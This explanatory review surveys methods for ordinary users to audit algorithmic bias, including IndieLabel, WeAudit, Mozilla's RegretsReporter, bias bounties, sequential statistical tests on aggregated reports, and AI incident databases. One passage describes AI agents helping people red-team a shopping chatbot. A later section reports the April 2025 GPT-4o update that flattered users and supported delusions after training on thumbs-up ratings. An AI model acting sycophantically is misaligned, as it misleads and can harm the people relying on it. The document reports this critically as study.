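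The tool also issued a warning when someone asked for "a cute toad". This false alarm wasted only a moment, but repeated ones could lead people to ignore the advice when it matters. S. Shyam Sundar, one of the researchers, suggests letting users switch the coaching on and off. That would reduce the annoyance, but the people who most need the advice might be the first to switch it off.

The designers of such a tool decide what counts as an inclusive request, and some users will disagree with them. The woman who asked for girls may simply have wanted a picture of girls. But leaving the decision to users also causes problems. Mack, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *Interface Support for Evaluating Disability Bias in AI-Generated Images* that participants wanted people in the pictures to "look" disabled, which sometimes reinforced stereotypes.

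A search engine could give similar advice when someone types a query, but it would have to be careful not to blame users for bias they didn't introduce. The query "CEO" isn't biased, and if the results show mostly men, rewording it doesn't fix the cause. A company may prefer coaching users to warning them about its own ranking, because coaching makes them responsible for the fix and may increase their trust. But coaching also adds frustration, which is a reason not to use it, especially if users can easily switch to a competitor.

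## Which tools help users investigate a system together?

Warnings, labels and dashboards help one person judge the results on her own screen. Showing that a system treats a group badly usually takes more material than one person can read, and more points of view than one person has. Few tools help with this. *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024), which surveyed 390 tools for auditing AI, notes that most research has focused on toolkits for evaluating systems. It calls for more work on tools for discovering and communicating harms.

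### IndieLabel: auditing thousands of comments from 20 ratings

IndieLabel lets people without technical training audit Perspective API, software that scores how toxic a comment is. Publishers such as The New York Times have used Perspective to flag comments for a moderator or to reject them automatically. Auditing a system like this normally means labelling thousands of its outputs by hand. *End-User Audits* (Lam, Gordon and colleagues, 2022) describes a way for people to label only a small sample and have a model predict the remaining labels.

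In the tool described in Stanford HAI's *A DIY Approach to Algorithmic Audits* (2022), a user first rates about 20 comments on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". The sample covers the whole range and includes extra comments near the boundary between toxic and non-toxic, where a small difference of opinion changes the outcome. The tool then trains a model of her opinions in about 30 seconds. It uses collaborative filtering, a technique common in recommender systems. If people who rated the first comments as she did considered another comment harmless, the model predicts that she would too. This requires data that keeps each rater's scores, because an average would hide who agreed with whom.

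Next she picks a topic from a menu or defines one with a string of words. IndieLabel charts the comments on that topic, showing where Perspective's scores match her predicted ratings and where they don't. She reads the comments where the two disagree, selects examples and adds notes explaining her view. An audit of several topics takes about half an hour and ends with a report she can send to the developer.

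Seventeen people without technical backgrounds used the tool independently. They found the same kinds of problems as earlier expert audits, and some that had received little attention. Perspective missed veiled forms of hate that perpetuate stigma, and it wrongly flagged slurs that marginalised communities have reclaimed. Participants also disagreed with each other. Some objected to a slur for people with an intellectual disability only when it was aimed at someone as an insult, while others thought nobody should use it at all. A single report therefore shows only that one person disagrees with the system, and a developer would need several from the same community before treating the disagreement as evidence of bias.

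The model can also predict the user's opinions incorrectly. Suppose she would agree with Perspective about 900 of 1,000 comments, and the model predicts her verdict correctly 85% of the time. It will find 85 of the 100 real disagreements but also produce 135 false ones, so about 61% of the disagreements on her chart will be the model's mistakes. She can discard those as she reads, but she has no reason to look for the 15 it missed, and the totals on the chart will still be wrong. The errors are likely to be worst for people whose views are rare among the original raters, because the model has few similar people to learn from, and those are often the people whose views the developer lacks. The user can improve the model by rating more comments, and a careful report would count only comments she had read.

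Lam told Stanford HAI that the same approach could audit a feed's ranking algorithm or a model that rates job applicants. But Perspective gives a comment the same score for every reader, while a feed scores each post for a particular reader. A version for feeds would have to predict how much a user wanted to see each candidate post and compare that with the order she got, which would show where the feed departs from her wishes. To find bias against providers, a group of users would then have to check whether those departures hurt some authors more than others. They would also need the candidate posts, which the platform may refuse to supply.

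Lam, Pan and colleagues announced a public version of IndieLabel in *Anyone Can Audit! Users Can Lead Their Own Algorithmic Audits with IndieLabel*. This version sends users' reports to a database of flaws in AI systems.

### WeAudit: comparing, discussing and verifying

Unlike IndieLabel, whose users work alone, WeAudit has users build on each other's findings. Deng and colleagues designed it after studying what users and AI practitioners needed (*WeAudit*, 2025). It covers AI systems that generate images from a written request, or prompt.

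A user begins by trying prompts and comparing the images they produce. She might put "a nurse" beside "a surgeon" and notice that one set shows mostly women and the other mostly men. She can also look at what other people have tried, which may suggest a kind of harm she hadn't considered, and read worked examples of earlier audits. She then fills in a structured report that describes what she found and why it could be harmful. Other users discuss the report, and a verification step collects further judgements on it.

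Other users can help check whether a suspected bias is real by generating new results themselves. If a fair image generator shows men in half its pictures of engineers, a set of five pictures will still contain four or more men about 19% of the time, so one user could easily report a bias that doesn't exist. If three users each generate a new set, the chance that all three sets look that skewed is under 1%. If they only look at the first user's pictures, they can tell her whether they would find such images harmful, but not whether the generator keeps producing them.

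In a three-week trial of the tool, 45 users wrote 164 reports, and the researchers then interviewed 10 practitioners who work on generative AI. The tool helped users notice and think through possible harms, including subtle ones that others had overlooked. Practitioners considered the reports specific enough to act on and were interested in adding them to their own evaluations, but they may not change their products as a result. There was no complete list of the generators' biases, so the study couldn't measure what share of them users found.

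Much of this would work for a search engine that gives everyone nearly the same results. Users could compare "nurse" with "surgeon" in an image search just as they do with a generator, and a shared search history would keep them from all testing the same few occupations. Repeating a search would help less, because the results would be almost the same each time. The group would need to vary the wording or the occupation to collect new evidence.

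A personalised feed is harder to investigate together because other users can't reproduce what the reporter saw. DeVos and colleagues' workshop participants had this problem when they tried to interpret an anonymous report about YouTube. *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (2026) similarly argues that existing audits of AI tools can miss harms that arise from how a person interacts with a personalised system. It adds that even audits by users often aim to give developers technical recommendations, which don't help the person at the time of the harm.

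### An AI assistant for the auditors

A later tool, described in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026), adapts WeAudit's steps for shopping assistants, which are chatbots that recommend products. One AI agent proposes things to try, another marks possible failures in the assistant's answers, and a third drafts the report. The user decides what to test, what counts as a failure and what to submit. A fourth agent combines the reports for the company's staff.

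Seventy-one people each audited an assistant with and without help from agents. With it, the average success rate of their attempts to make the assistant fail rose from 4.0% to 14.2%, and individuals tried a wider range of attacks. But the suggestions also influenced what people tried next, and people often accepted the agents' verdicts and drafts with little change.

That is a serious problem for a method that depends on people's own judgement. If 20 users approve the same agent's verdict without much thought, a company may count 20 opinions when it has only one, and all 20 will share the agent's blind spots. Having users record their own verdicts before seeing the agent's would help keep their judgements independent. Four practitioners who examined the results wanted to know which areas the audit had covered, whether they could reproduce each failure after a fix, and how well the auditing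 agents worked.

### Data donation and RegretsReporter

In data donation, people agree to share records of what a platform showed them, often by installing a browser extension that collects the records automatically. The Ada Lovelace Institute considers audits based on these records useful for finding out whether people with different profiles see different content, a comparison a single user can't make.

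RegretsReporter, an extension from the Mozilla Foundation, combined automatic records with users' judgement. Users who regretted watching a YouTube video could click the extension's icon to send a report, which could include how they had reached the video. For *YouTube Regrets* (2021), Mozilla recruited 37,380 volunteers and received 3,362 reports from 91 countries between July 2020 and May 2021. At least nine in ten volunteers therefore sent no reports.

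Mozilla found that volunteers were 40% more likely to regret a video YouTube had recommended than one they had searched for. The difference could arise because people who search for a video have a better idea of what they will get. This comparison is still more useful than the best-known finding, that recommendations accounted for 71% of the regretted videos. A YouTube executive had said in 2018 that recommendations accounted for over 70% of the time people spent watching, so a similar share of regrets would be unsurprising even if recommended videos were no worse than others.

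The rate of regrets was 60% higher in countries where English isn't a primary language, which is the finding closest to algorithmic bias. YouTube may have served those viewers worse. But the participants were volunteers, and people who install a Mozilla extension in Brazil may differ from those who do so in Canada in more than language. Each volunteer also decided what counted as a regret. Research assistants judged that only about 12% of the reported videos broke YouTube's own rules on what can be posted or recommended.

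Mozilla's second study, *Does This Button Work?* (2022), produced stronger evidence because it randomly assigned its 22,722 participants to groups. The extension added a "stop recommending" button to YouTube's videos. Depending on the group, pressing the button sent YouTube a "dislike", "not interested", "don't recommend channel" or a request to remove the video from the participant's history. In a control group, it sent nothing. Mozilla then used a model trained on people's judgements of video similarity to measure how often YouTube recommended videos like the ones participants had rejected.

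In Mozilla's study, "don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of unwanted recommendations compared with the control group. Removing a video from the history prevented 29%, "dislike" 12% and "not interested" 11%. A single user who pressed "not interested" and still got similar videos couldn't have known whether the button had failed or had reduced their number. Mozilla could tell because it had data on more than 500 million recommendations from thousands of people. The study tested only these controls, but an extension could test for bias by randomising a profile setting in the same way.

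In *Sociotechnical Audits*, Lam, Pandit and colleagues recorded the ads shown to 244 participants for a week, then paired participants at random and swapped their ads for another week. People responded better to the ads targeted at them but began to get used to their partner's ads within that week, which recording alone would not have revealed.

A more recent project, the National Internet Observatory at Northeastern University in Boston, collects data for many studies at once. Feal, Gleason and colleagues describe it in *Introduction to National Internet Observatory* (2024). Volunteers in the United States install a browser extension, a phone app or both, and also answer surveys. The surveys can supply people's own account of their age, gender or politics, which the LinkedIn auditors had to guess from names. The phone app helps because a browser extension can't see what happens inside the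 apps where many people read their feeds. But approved researchers choose the questions, so a volunteer who suspects a particular bias can't query the data herself.

Data donation also depends on whether the platform allows it. In August 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers at New York University whose extension collected political ads from volunteers, citing privacy. Even if the platform doesn't object, a page redesign can break an extension until someone updates it.

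### Invented people as test subjects

Users who don't want to share their own data can test a system with invented profiles. *Why am I seeing this* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents a "sandbox" for investigating why users see particular ads. For example, a user who thinks she gets jewellery ads because she is a woman can choose to test gender. A language model writes personas that differ mainly in gender, each with its own browsing history and weekly schedule. The sandbox loads these personas into a browser, visits real websites and collects the ads. A language model then rates which kind of person each ad seems to target, so the user can see whether the ads change with gender.

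The software recognised ads with 96.5% accuracy in a test on 205 websites. Fifteen people tried the sandbox, liked using it and found links between traits and ads that fitted their suspicions, but these links don't prove the suspicions right. The personas differ "mainly" in one trait, and experts who reviewed them noticed some stereotyping. If the model gives its female persona a history full of jewellery shops, the ads may reflect the history rather than the gender. The model that rates the ads may have the same stereotypes and label a jewellery ad as aimed at women regardless of who received it. Giving every persona the same history and counting ads by product instead of by apparent target would remove both problems, but make the personas less realistic.

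*Designing an Intervention Tool for End-User Algorithm Audits in Personalized Recommendation Systems* (2024) proposes a tool that uses prompts to guide people through an audit of their own recommendations and charts to show them the results.

### Prizes for finding bias

A bias bounty pays people for finding bias in a system, as security bounties pay for finding flaws in software. Twitter ran one in the summer of 2021 on an image-cropping model it had largely stopped using. It published the model and code, gave entrants about a week, and scored entries on criteria such as the severity of the harm and how many people it affected. First prize was $3,500.

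The winner, graduate student Bogdan Kulynych, generated artificial faces and altered them gradually to raise the model's score. The changes tended to make the faces slimmer, younger, lighter-skinned and more stereotypically feminine. This took skill in machine learning, but Lam, Pan and colleagues point out that Twitter also received successful submissions from people without that expertise. Roya Pakzad, a human-rights researcher, won third prize by testing memes with text in both English and Arabic. She found that the crop favoured the English, a bias that users who tested pairs of faces in 2020 had not looked for.

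Twitter's judges had to decide how to compare a bias about age with one about language. Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth avoid that decision in *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties* (2022). In their method, a submission has two parts: a rule that defines a group, and a model that makes fewer errors than the current one for people in that group. The organiser tests the claim on data the entrant hasn't seen. If it holds, the system starts using the new model for that group and keeps the old one for everybody else. Overall error then falls by

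fall in error = share of people in the group × (old error for the group − new error for the group)

Suppose a job board predicts whether employers will want to interview each applicant. A user suspects that it misjudges the 5% of applicants who took a year off to care for a parent. If the current model is wrong about 30% of them and her model about 20%, overall error falls by 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, or half a percentage point. If the organiser accepts only improvements of at least that size, the contest can accept at most 200 submissions, even though nobody listed the groups in advance, because error can't fall below zero.

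Groups can overlap, so a fix for one may hurt another. For example, the carers' model might do worse for applicants over 50, a group that an earlier submission had helped. The system would then return applicants over 50 to the version that worked better for them. An accepted fix therefore doesn't worsen results for groups whose submissions had already succeeded.

The method also distinguishes between two reasons for a high error rate. If the board often misjudges carers because its model is poor, someone can submit a better one. If carers' prospects are simply hard to predict, nobody can improve on the board's model, and no submission is accepted. But the method relies on recorded outcomes, so if those reflect employers' prejudice against carers, a fairer model will look worse and be rejected. The method also measures prediction errors and doesn't measure exposure.

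Building a better model is demanding for an ordinary user. In a later trial, *Diversified Ensembling* (2024), 46 teams used the method to predict incomes from American census survey data. Users who know of a neglected group but can't train a model would need a partner or an organiser to train one for them.

### A workbench for affected people

*Empowering Stakeholders with Participatory Auditing of Predictive AI* (Di Campli San Vito, Fringi, Johnston et al., 2026) examines what people without AI expertise need to do a participatory audit. Seventeen patient representatives, teachers and parents took part in design workshops about two applications. One predicts which patients in Scotland are likely to need hospital treatment in the next year. The other, a prototype, analyses children's speech to help specialists understand the children's bonds with caregivers.

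Participants easily thought of possible effects, including some missing from existing lists of AI harms, but deciding how to measure them was much harder. According to the University of Glasgow's *New research could empower non-experts to help create trustworthy AI applications* (2026), participants found this daunting but responded well to step-by-step prompts and examples of measures from earlier work. They also wanted to record both benefits and harms, know who was running the audit, and have a third option when neither "pass" nor "fail" fitted.

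Measurement would be at least as difficult for a ranking. A participant can easily say that a job board shouldn't hide women, but she then has to choose between parity and exposure in proportion to relevance, and decide whom to count. It would help to show her two lists that pass different tests and ask which she considers fair. Someone else could then turn her choice into a formula.

The same research project, PHAWM, released a free workbench for these audits in February 2026. The University of Glasgow's *Research project launches free tool to make AI safer and more trustworthy* (2026) describes four stages. An organiser first explains the system in plain language, then invites its users and the people its decisions affect. Each participant identifies possible good and bad effects, chooses how to measure them, and passes or fails the system against their own criteria. Finally, the organiser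 collects the results and can draw up an action plan.

Participants set the standards, but the organiser decides who takes part, how to describe the system and what to do with the results. A company that invited only satisfied customers could get many passes. Communities can use the workbench as well as companies, but they would have trouble completing the first stage if the company told them little about the system. Participants may also become less critical of a system they trust, as may have happened in the Glasgow search workshops.

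### Choosing among the tools

| Tool or method | Who chooses the question | Access needed | Evidence produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| IndieLabel | The user chooses topics and is the standard | The system's scores, and many people's individual ratings | Examples and predicted disagreements |
| WeAudit | Users choose prompts | A system that anyone can query | Side-by-side outputs, reports and other users' judgements |
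| RegretsReporter | Mozilla, though volunteers decide what they regret | Volunteers' browsers | Records of real use and, in 2022, a randomised comparison |
| Persona sandbox | The user chooses a trait | Websites that respond to invented browsing data | Ads shown to different personas |
| Twitter's bounty | Twitter chose the system, entrants chose the bias | The model and its code | Demonstrations of bias |
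| Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth's method | Entrants name a group | Data with known outcomes, and the current model's predictions | A tested improvement for that group |
| PHAWM workbench | The organiser chooses the system, participants set criteria | The organiser's information about the system | A pass or fail from each participant |

Users have the most freedom when they can query a system themselves, but then they see only its outputs. Methods that can explain or correct a bias more precisely usually need a model, scores or outcomes that the company holds. Data donation is a partial exception, because volunteers can collect large samples without the company's help, and random assignment can identify a cause. However, somebody has to recruit the volunteers, maintain the software and analyse the data. A university or foundation has usually done this work and chosen the question.

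The women who suspected LinkedIn of bias could combine these methods to run the coin-toss test of the gender setting. They could use a shared forum like WeAudit's to agree on the claim and recruit participants, and an extension to assign each participant's setting and collect everyone's figures.

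## How can many individual reports become evidence of bias?

One person's complaint about a ranking proves little, but a thousand complaints can show how reports are distributed across groups. In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Dai and colleagues turn this into a test that compares a group's share of the reports with its share of the reference population, which is everyone who could have reported a harm.

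Suppose a job board has 10,000 users, and 2,000 of them are over 50. The board receives 1,000 reports of unsuitable recommendations, each from a different user, and 350 come from the over-50s. This group makes up 20% of users but files 35% of reports, so it is over-represented by a factor of 0.35 / 0.20 = 1.75. The over-50s may be getting worse recommendations, or they may just be more likely to report bad ones.

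### Harm or readiness to complain?

To separate these explanations, Dai and colleagues define the report-to-incidence ratio:

report-to-incidence ratio = P(report) / P(harm)

If 20% of all users suffer the harm and 10% send a report, the ratio of reporting to harm is 0.5. Each group's ratio uses only its own members. A ratio can exceed 1 because people sometimes report harms that didn't happen.

Relative risk is a group's rate of harm divided by the average rate across all users. A rate of harm equals the reporting rate divided by the report-to-incidence ratio, so

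relative risk = (group's reporting rate / average reporting rate) / (group's ratio / average ratio)

By Bayes' rule, the first fraction equals the group's over-representation. In the example, 17.5% of the over-50s sent a report and 10% of all users did, which gives 1.75 again. So if a group is over-represented by a factor of at least β, and its report-to-incidence ratio is at most b times the average, then

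relative risk ≥ β / b

If the over-50s' ratio is at most 1.25 times the average, their risk is at least 1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4 times the average. A ratio of 0.625 instead of 0.5 would mean that 560 of the 2,000 over-50s (28%) suffered the harm, compared with 20% of all users.

Now suppose a campaign urges the over-50s to report, and b rises to 3. The bound falls to 1.75 / 3 = 0.58, so the reports no longer show whether the over-50s are better off than average, worse off or the same.

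The reports alone aren't enough to estimate b, so someone has to assume a value or use other evidence, for example by investigating a random sample of users from each group. But b depends only on differences between groups, so if everyone became half as likely to report, b would stay the same and the test would just take longer.

Large groups pose a different problem because their size limits how over-represented they can be in the reports. If women are half of a platform's users, their share of reports can be at most twice their share of users, even if every report comes from a woman. If women might also be twice as likely as the average user to report a problem, no number of reports can show that their risk is above average.

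### Testing after every report

A factor of 1.75 is weak evidence when there are few reports. If the over-50s sent 7 of the first 20 reports, the factor would already be 1.75, but a group with no tendency to report more would send 7 or more about 9% of the time. An administrator could wait for a fixed number of reports, but people might suffer in the meantime. Running an ordinary 5% test after every report is no better, because each test adds another chance of a false alarm.

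Dai and colleagues use sequential tests, which limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however many reports arrive. They also apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides that limit by the number of groups. With a 10% limit and 29 groups, each group's test may have only a 0.34% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

The sequential Z-test counts a group's reports and flags the group when the count passes a threshold. The threshold is the count expected from a group over-represented by a factor of exactly β, plus a margin for chance and for repeated checking. If the administrator tests only the over-50s, with β = 1.2 and a 5% limit, the expected count after 1,000 reports is 240 and the threshold is about 304. If the administrator tested only once, after all 1,000 reports, the threshold would be about 262. The sequential threshold is higher mostly because it allows for the 999 earlier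 checks.

The over-50s' 350 reports are well above that threshold. If their share stayed at 35% throughout, the test would flag them after about 330 reports in total. Confirming a factor of 1.5 would take about 1,700 reports, because 1.5 is closer to the true value. For a group a tenth as large, with 2% of users and 3.5% of reports, confirming even a factor of 1.2 would take about 37,000 reports. Small minorities may therefore wait much longer for evidence of an equally severe bias.

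These figures come from the cautious version of the Z-test, whose guarantee holds from the first report. An approximate version uses a smaller margin and usually flags groups sooner, but its guarantee is reliable only once many reports have arrived. Dai and colleagues therefore require a minimum number of reports before it can flag a group.

The other test works like a series of bets, starting with $1. Before each report arrives, the bettor bets that it will come from someone over 50. The odds would be fair if the group's share of reports were 24%, which is β = 1.2 times its share of users. With a bet of moderate size, a report from the group multiplies the money by 1.38 and any other report multiplies it by 0.88. At a share of 24%, the money stays the same on average (0.24 × 1.38 + 0.76 × 0.88 = 1). At 35%, it grows by an average of 5.5% per report.

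In a fair or losing game, the chance of ever turning $1 into $20 is at most one in 20, so flagging a group when the test reaches $20 keeps the chance of a false alarm to at most 5%. With 29 groups and a 10% limit across all of them, the target for each group would be $290. The test also adjusts the size of its bets based on earlier reports.

### Young men and a vaccine side effect

Dai and colleagues first tried the method on a harm that doctors had already confirmed, the increased risk of myocarditis (inflammation of the heart muscle) among young men who received COVID-19 vaccines. They ran the tests on the myocarditis reports in VAERS, the American database of possible vaccine side effects, in the order the reports had arrived in 2021. They compared 29 groups defined by age, sex or both, and set a 10% limit on false alarms.

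β is set at 2 on the assumption that no group sends false reports at more than twice the average rate of all reports. Under that assumption, if a group is over-represented among reports by more than a factor of 2, some of its reports must describe real cases.

| Test | Reports before it flagged men aged 18–29 | Reports before it flagged boys aged 12–17 |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate Z-test | 34 (22 February) | 256 (10 May) |
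| Cautious Z-test | 69 (28 March) | 530 (30 May) |
| Betting test | 61 (23 March) | 241 (8 May) |

The younger group came later partly because regulators did not authorise a vaccine for ages 12 to 15 until May. In early 2021 doctors were still publishing individual cases, and studies had not yet identified young men as the worst-affected group. The method might have found the pattern sooner, but the researchers already knew which side effect to look for.

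They also had a good reference population, because the government tracks who has received a vaccine. But they had to estimate the number of vaccinated young men by combining separate figures for age and sex. VAERS reports don't include race, so the tests could not have detected a racial difference.

### Simulated complaints about mortgages

The second experiment is closer to algorithmic bias. In 2021 The Markup, a news organisation, reported that American lenders' 2019 decisions showed racial disparities even among applicants with similar finances. Dai and colleagues took about 183,000 rejected applications from three large lenders and simulated what would have happened if the applicants had been able to complain. They counted a rejection as a harm only if the applicant's debts were low relative to income, and tested 115 groups defined by combinations of race, sex and age.

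The researchers tried three patterns of reporting. In the first, people with healthy finances were the most likely to complain. In the second, everyone complained. In the third, people with the weakest finances complained most. The table shows how many reports the betting test needed on average before it flagged its first group.

| β | Healthiest finances complain most | Everyone complains | Weakest finances complain most |
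|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 638 | 519 | 403 |
| 1.4 | 1,542 | 1,073 | 718 |
| 1.6 | 4,157 | 2,714 | 1,688 |
| 1.8 | 16,425 | 9,977 | 4,629 |

Less reliable complaints triggered alarms sooner because they exaggerated the differences between groups. The groups that the betting test flagged had actually suffered more, with average relative risks between 1.65 and 1.98. The conservative Z-test needed more reports than the betting test. In the easiest comparison with reliable complaints, it needed 2,002 rather than 638.

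The approximate Z-test was much faster but could flag groups that faced little extra risk. With β = 1.6 and the least reliable complaints, it needed only 271 reports, but the groups it flagged had an average relative risk of 1.05. The formula allows for this because, under that pattern, some group's report-to-incidence ratio was 2.7 times the average, so the guaranteed relative risk was only 1.6 / 2.7 = 0.59. A sequential test limits false alarms about who is over-represented among the reports, but it can't guarantee that the reports are true.

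Dai and colleagues recommend starting with a low β and raising it if the test flags a group quickly. This is statistically valid and gives an idea of how severe the disparity is.

### Why rankings are a hard case

A job seeker whom the board never showed a vacancy will report the omission only if she suspects it, because she has nothing like a myocarditis patient's diagnosis or a rejected borrower's letter. Groups differ in how readily they suspect bias, as Black and white participants did in the Penn State experiments. If one group is better at noticing bias, its report-to-incidence ratio will be higher even if nobody exaggerates.

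The reference population can also be hard to define. Suppose women are 40% of a network's members but 55% of those who post regularly, and that 55% of reports about falling reach come from women. Women are then over-represented in the reports by a factor of 1.375 compared with all members, but not compared with regular posters, who are the people with reach to lose. Outsiders rarely know either share, and a platform may not know its users' race.

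Campaigns also violate the assumption, in the basic version of the method, that reports arrive independently, because people in a campaign prompt each other to report. Anyone collecting reports about LinkedIn in November 2025, for example, would probably have received a surge from women who had read about the profile switch. An administrator could analyse the earlier reports separately, but many women may not have known before the campaign that there was anything to report.

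Attention affects reporting even in well-established systems. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026), which collects aviation-safety records from several countries, cites research on American airlines in which accidents helped predict later voluntary reports. An increase like this doesn't change b if it is the same in every group, but publicity about one group's complaints is likely to affect that group most.

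Even a correct result doesn't establish unfairness. The over-50s might get worse recommendations because fewer employers on the board need their skills. The mortgage experiment partly avoided this problem by counting only rejections of people with healthy finances. An audit of a job board would need a similar definition of an unfair outcome, such as not showing someone a vacancy she was qualified for, and the data to apply it. An auditor can use reports to decide which group to examine first, then compare matched profiles to look for the cause.

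### Aggregated individual reporting

The reporting test is one way to carry out a broader proposal. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, updated in June 2026, describe a system with three components:

- People who use or are affected by one particular system report their own experiences of it.
- An administrator combines the reports over time to find out how the system behaves.
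- Certain findings lead the administrator to act, for instance by starting an investigation.

A form like WeAudit's could supply the first component. For the job board, it might ask users for their age group, what they searched for and what seemed wrong. A charity could then run the sequential test on each age group and commission an audit with matched profiles if the test flagged one. The job board could also be the administrator. It knows its reference population and can change the ranking, but it might ignore or hide an embarrassing result.

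The second component is often missing. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau runs a public complaints database and forwards each complaint to the bank concerned, which must respond. Researchers have found worrying patterns in these complaints, but Dai, Raji and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that resulted from them. VAERS, by contrast, looks for side effects that appear unusually often. Dai, Raji and colleagues also discuss FairFare, which collects pay data from ride-hailing drivers. Its statistics helped drivers organise and influenced legislation.

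Reports can also be combined without a formal test. Hospital staff who use an AI tool to write up medical appointments have described its mistakes in their own words, and researchers grouped similar comments. Such reports might show, for example, that the tool makes mistakes with medicines that patients must take on a schedule. This approach can reveal problems nobody thought to test for, but a cluster of comments doesn't show how common the problem is. As of June 2026, Dai, Raji and colleagues knew of no public system of this kind in mainstream use for AI.

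### Databases of AI incidents

The best-known collections of AI failures draw mainly on news coverage. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020) explains that the AI Incident Database follows the example of aviation's shared accident records, which have improved safety, and of a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Volunteers send the database mostly news articles, which editors sort into incidents. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that uses language models to find incidents in the news.

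*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents and the OECD's monitor held 9,218. The difference is partly due to their methods. The OECD's software groups articles within a four-day window, so it can count one event several times if coverage continues for longer. In the AI Incident Database, 123 named contributors supplied 4,932 of the 5,866 submissions, so a few people's reading habits strongly affect what it contains.

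The number of reports could rise because AI is more likely to cause harm each time it's used, because more people use it, or because journalists pay more attention. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of conversations in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They estimate that these conversations increased between 2024 and 2025, but that chatbot use grew faster, so the harm per use fell. An incident database can't show whether harm per use rose or fell because it doesn't record how many people used each system without harm.

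These databases include ranking problems. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from November 2024 in which changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. The entry alone doesn't show whether Google treated these outlets worse than comparable publishers, because that would require traffic figures for other outlets too. Companies seldom fill such gaps. Allmendinger and colleagues found that the companies behind the AI systems had reported fewer than 2% of incidents themselves.

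News coverage also favours sudden, dramatic events. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) analyses 1,331 incidents involving children, none of which includes a child's own account. It warns that harms that build up slowly are probably under-counted because they rarely produce a single event to report. A woman who loses 2% of her audience each month has the same problem, since no journalist will write about any one of those months.

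*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that coverage may also decline as AI becomes routine. Public interest in AI inflates the number of incidents in the AI Incident Database, but under-reporting probably has a much larger effect, according to the paper.

### The ChatGPT update that users rejected

Complaints on social media can bring quick results without a formal reporting system. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Users complained that it flattered them and agreed with almost anything, behaviour that researchers call sycophancy. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that the model even supported delusions and destructive ideas.

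According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April and had concluded by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI already had a great deal of feedback before the release. Its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI released it because the users had responded well. OpenAI had also trained the new version on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it believes helped weaken the part of the training that had limited flattery.

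Combining feedback from many people isn't enough if the feedback measures the wrong thing. A thumbs-up records that someone liked an answer, and people often like flattery. In its first statement on the matter, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025), OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

Dai, Raji and colleagues suggest that X acted as a rough aggregation system, because likes and reposts showed that many people had the same complaint. That is plausible, but OpenAI was also monitoring its own data, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the posts mattered. The problem was also unusually easy to publicise because it seemed to affect everyone and screenshots of the absurd praise were funny. Around the same time, people on Reddit described relatives who had developed spiritual delusions while using ChatGPT over several weeks. Those accounts reached national magazines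 but led to no comparable public action. If a job board hid vacancies from one group, the bias would be harder to publicise because users would have no similar screenshot to share.

Systematic analysis of public posts can find less obvious trends. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) studied 137,154 posts from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Posts about using it for therapy or companionship began increasing soon after GPT-4o's release in May 2024. The paper's monitoring method would have detected the growth in emotional engagement by October 2024, about six months before the rollback.

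However, the forum has no reference population to compare the posts against. Reddit's users tend to be young, male, white and educated, and people post about what seems new or upsetting. A topic's share of posts can therefore rise or fall even if the share of ChatGPT users affected stays the same. The posts also do not reliably state the writer's age, race or gender, which a test for bias between groups would need.

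### False reports, privacy and silence

Anyone who knows how the reporting test works can try to manipulate it. Suppose the job board gets 1,000 genuine reports, and 20% come from the over-50s. If someone adds 231 fake reports under the names of over-50s, the group's share rises to 35%. Fake reports can also hide a disparity. If the over-50s sent 350 of the 1,000 genuine reports, 750 fake ones from younger people would reduce their share to 20%.

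Accepting one report per verified account would make both attacks harder. It would also prevent duplicates, which *Underwriting the Agent Economy* identifies as a possible problem in the notices users send to platforms under EU law. But a coordinated campaign can consist entirely of real people with real accounts, many of whom sincerely believe they have suffered bias. An administrator could investigate a random sample of reports from each group and estimate how many are well founded. Investigating reports about a ranking usually requires the platform's logs.

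The usefulness of reports also depends on what the form asks for. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025) examined American reporting systems for medicine, transport and digital security. They warn that very broad criteria can hide serious cases among trivial ones, and recommend requiring reports only for severe, clearly defined events while accepting voluntary reports of lesser harms. That would suit dangerous failures better than ranking bias, where each person's loss may be small even when the overall pattern is serious. A job board might instead ask everyone the same narrow question, such as whether it had failed to show them a vacancy they were qualified for.

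Verification conflicts with privacy because the test requires information about which groups a person belongs to, which may mean asking about race, disability or sexuality. With 115 groups, some combinations of traits could identify a person. Aviation offers a partial solution. NASA collects confidential safety reports for the US aviation regulator, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites this arrangement as a way to encourage reporting. According to Gailmard and colleagues, people who report are also protected from civil liability and from penalties such as losing a flying licence. An independent body could likewise check the identities of people who report a job board and give the board only group totals.

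Confidentiality matters because fear stops people from reporting. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* cites interviews with pilots in Greece who said they feared blame, stigma and damage to their careers. A job seeker might worry that employers would learn of her complaint, or a creator that a platform would punish her for it. Other people don't know they can report, or don't think it is worth the effort.

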